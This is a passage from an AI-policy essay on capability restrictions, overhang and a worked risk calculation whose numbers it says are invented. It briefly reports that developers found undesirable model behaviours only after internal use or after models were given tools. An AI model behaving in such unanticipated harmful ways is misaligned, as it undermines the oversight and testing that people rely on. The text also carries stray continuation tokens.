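So under a narrow limit, a company moves its chips to other models and can move them back on the day the limit ends. One week is too short, however, to show whether a long restriction would lead companies to buy fewer chips, as it might if they expected to earn less from them. An agreement can also cap the number of chips or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps. Chips matter mainly for development restraint, since leaving hacking out of a model doesn't stop its developer from training a larger one.

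Better algorithms could also build up during a limit, because researchers can keep finding them in small experiments while large training runs are forbidden. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports this worry, because it suggests that better training after the first stage can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. But researchers need a lot of computing power to test ideas, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. The draft treaty would restrict the research itself, which would reduce this kind of overhang if governments could enforce the restriction.

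Overhang also affects limits on a single ability, and more effective limits create more of it. Lifting Moonshot's cuts would raise K3.1 Pro's score on the company's hacking test by only 9.5 points, but the increase would be 57 points if the cuts had kept the model at its predecessor's level. A developer therefore has more reason to lift a very effective limit gradually.

People learn about a technology by using it, and a restriction can deprive them of that experience. OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's undesirable behaviors only when employees used it, and Anthropic's chat-based safety training looked adequate until its models had tools. Falling costs could make this worse. If the price of a restricted ability fell as fast as the prices of other AI abilities, an ability restricted for two years would become available at less than 1% of what it would have cost at the start,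 and many people could begin using it at once. This is a guess, because an ability that nobody sells has no observable price.

If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organisations are slow to adopt AI, a sudden release won't have sudden effects in most of the economy, though criminals may well adopt it faster than hospitals do. Developers can also release an ability in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. A single company can do more about this sort of overhang than about the other two.

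### Comparing the risk now with the risk later

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the world will at some point move from restricted AI systems to unrestricted ones, and that the move carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it happens now. A restriction would put it off for three years, and each of those years carries a 1% risk of its own, from misuse of existing systems, a secret project or something unrelated to AI. The total risk is then

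R = 1 − (1 − a)ᵀ × (1 − m × r),

where r is the risk of making the move now, a is the risk per year of waiting, T is the number of years, and m is the factor by which the risk of the move changes in the meantime. The formula multiplies the chance of getting through the wait by the chance of getting through the move, and subtracts the result from 1.

If safety work halves the risk of the move, m is 0.5 and the total is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 13%.

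| What happens | Risk of the move | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20% | 20% |
| Three years, and safety work halves the risk | 10% | About 13% |
| Three years, and safety work achieves nothing | 20% | About 22% |
| Three years, safety work halves the risk, and overhang doubles it again | 20% | About 22% |
| Three years, safety work achieves nothing, and overhang doubles the risk | 40% | About 42% |

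The restriction reduces the total only if

m < [1 − (1 − r) / (1 − a)ᵀ] / r.

With these numbers, the right-hand side is about 0.88, so the net effect of safety work and overhang must reduce the risk of the move to less than 88% of its starting value, or from 20% to below about 17.5%. That is a modest reduction, but the threshold depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 0.1% a year, the break-even point is 99%, so almost any improvement is enough. At 3% a year, the risk of the move has to fall to about 62% of its starting value.

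The length of the restriction is the input with the best evidence, and that evidence doesn't support three years for a company acting alone. Suppose safety work halves the risk every three years at a steady rate. A restriction of three months, roughly Raschka's gap, lowers total risk from 20% to 19.1%. Six months, closer to the gap in hacking, lowers it to 18.2%. If a law keeps the restriction in place, total risk keeps falling until about the seventh year, when it reaches 10.5%. After that, each year of waiting adds more risk than safety work removes.

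The other inputs are mostly guesses. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%, so a figure of 1% assumes that most of the danger during the wait comes from AI. Nobody has measured the risk of the move itself. Researchers have evidence that safety work can reduce bad behaviour in current models, but results on how well the improvements carry over to new situations are mixed, and none can be converted into a percentage reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The evidence on overhang shows how it could arise but gives almost no idea of its size.

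The calculation also leaves out the benefits people forgo while they wait. These may be small for a restriction on hacking or virology, but for a halt on all stronger systems they could include the lives that better medicine would have saved, a loss Carlsmith counts against delay.

It also doesn't account for who gains the lead. Suppose careful developers restrict their systems, but a reckless one might ignore the limit and build the unrestricted version at once. Because it takes less care, it would face a 40% risk instead of 20%. If everyone else's restriction would bring the total risk down to 13%, restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of such a breakout is below about 27%. The chance could easily be higher when the reckless developer is three months behind and no law binds it.
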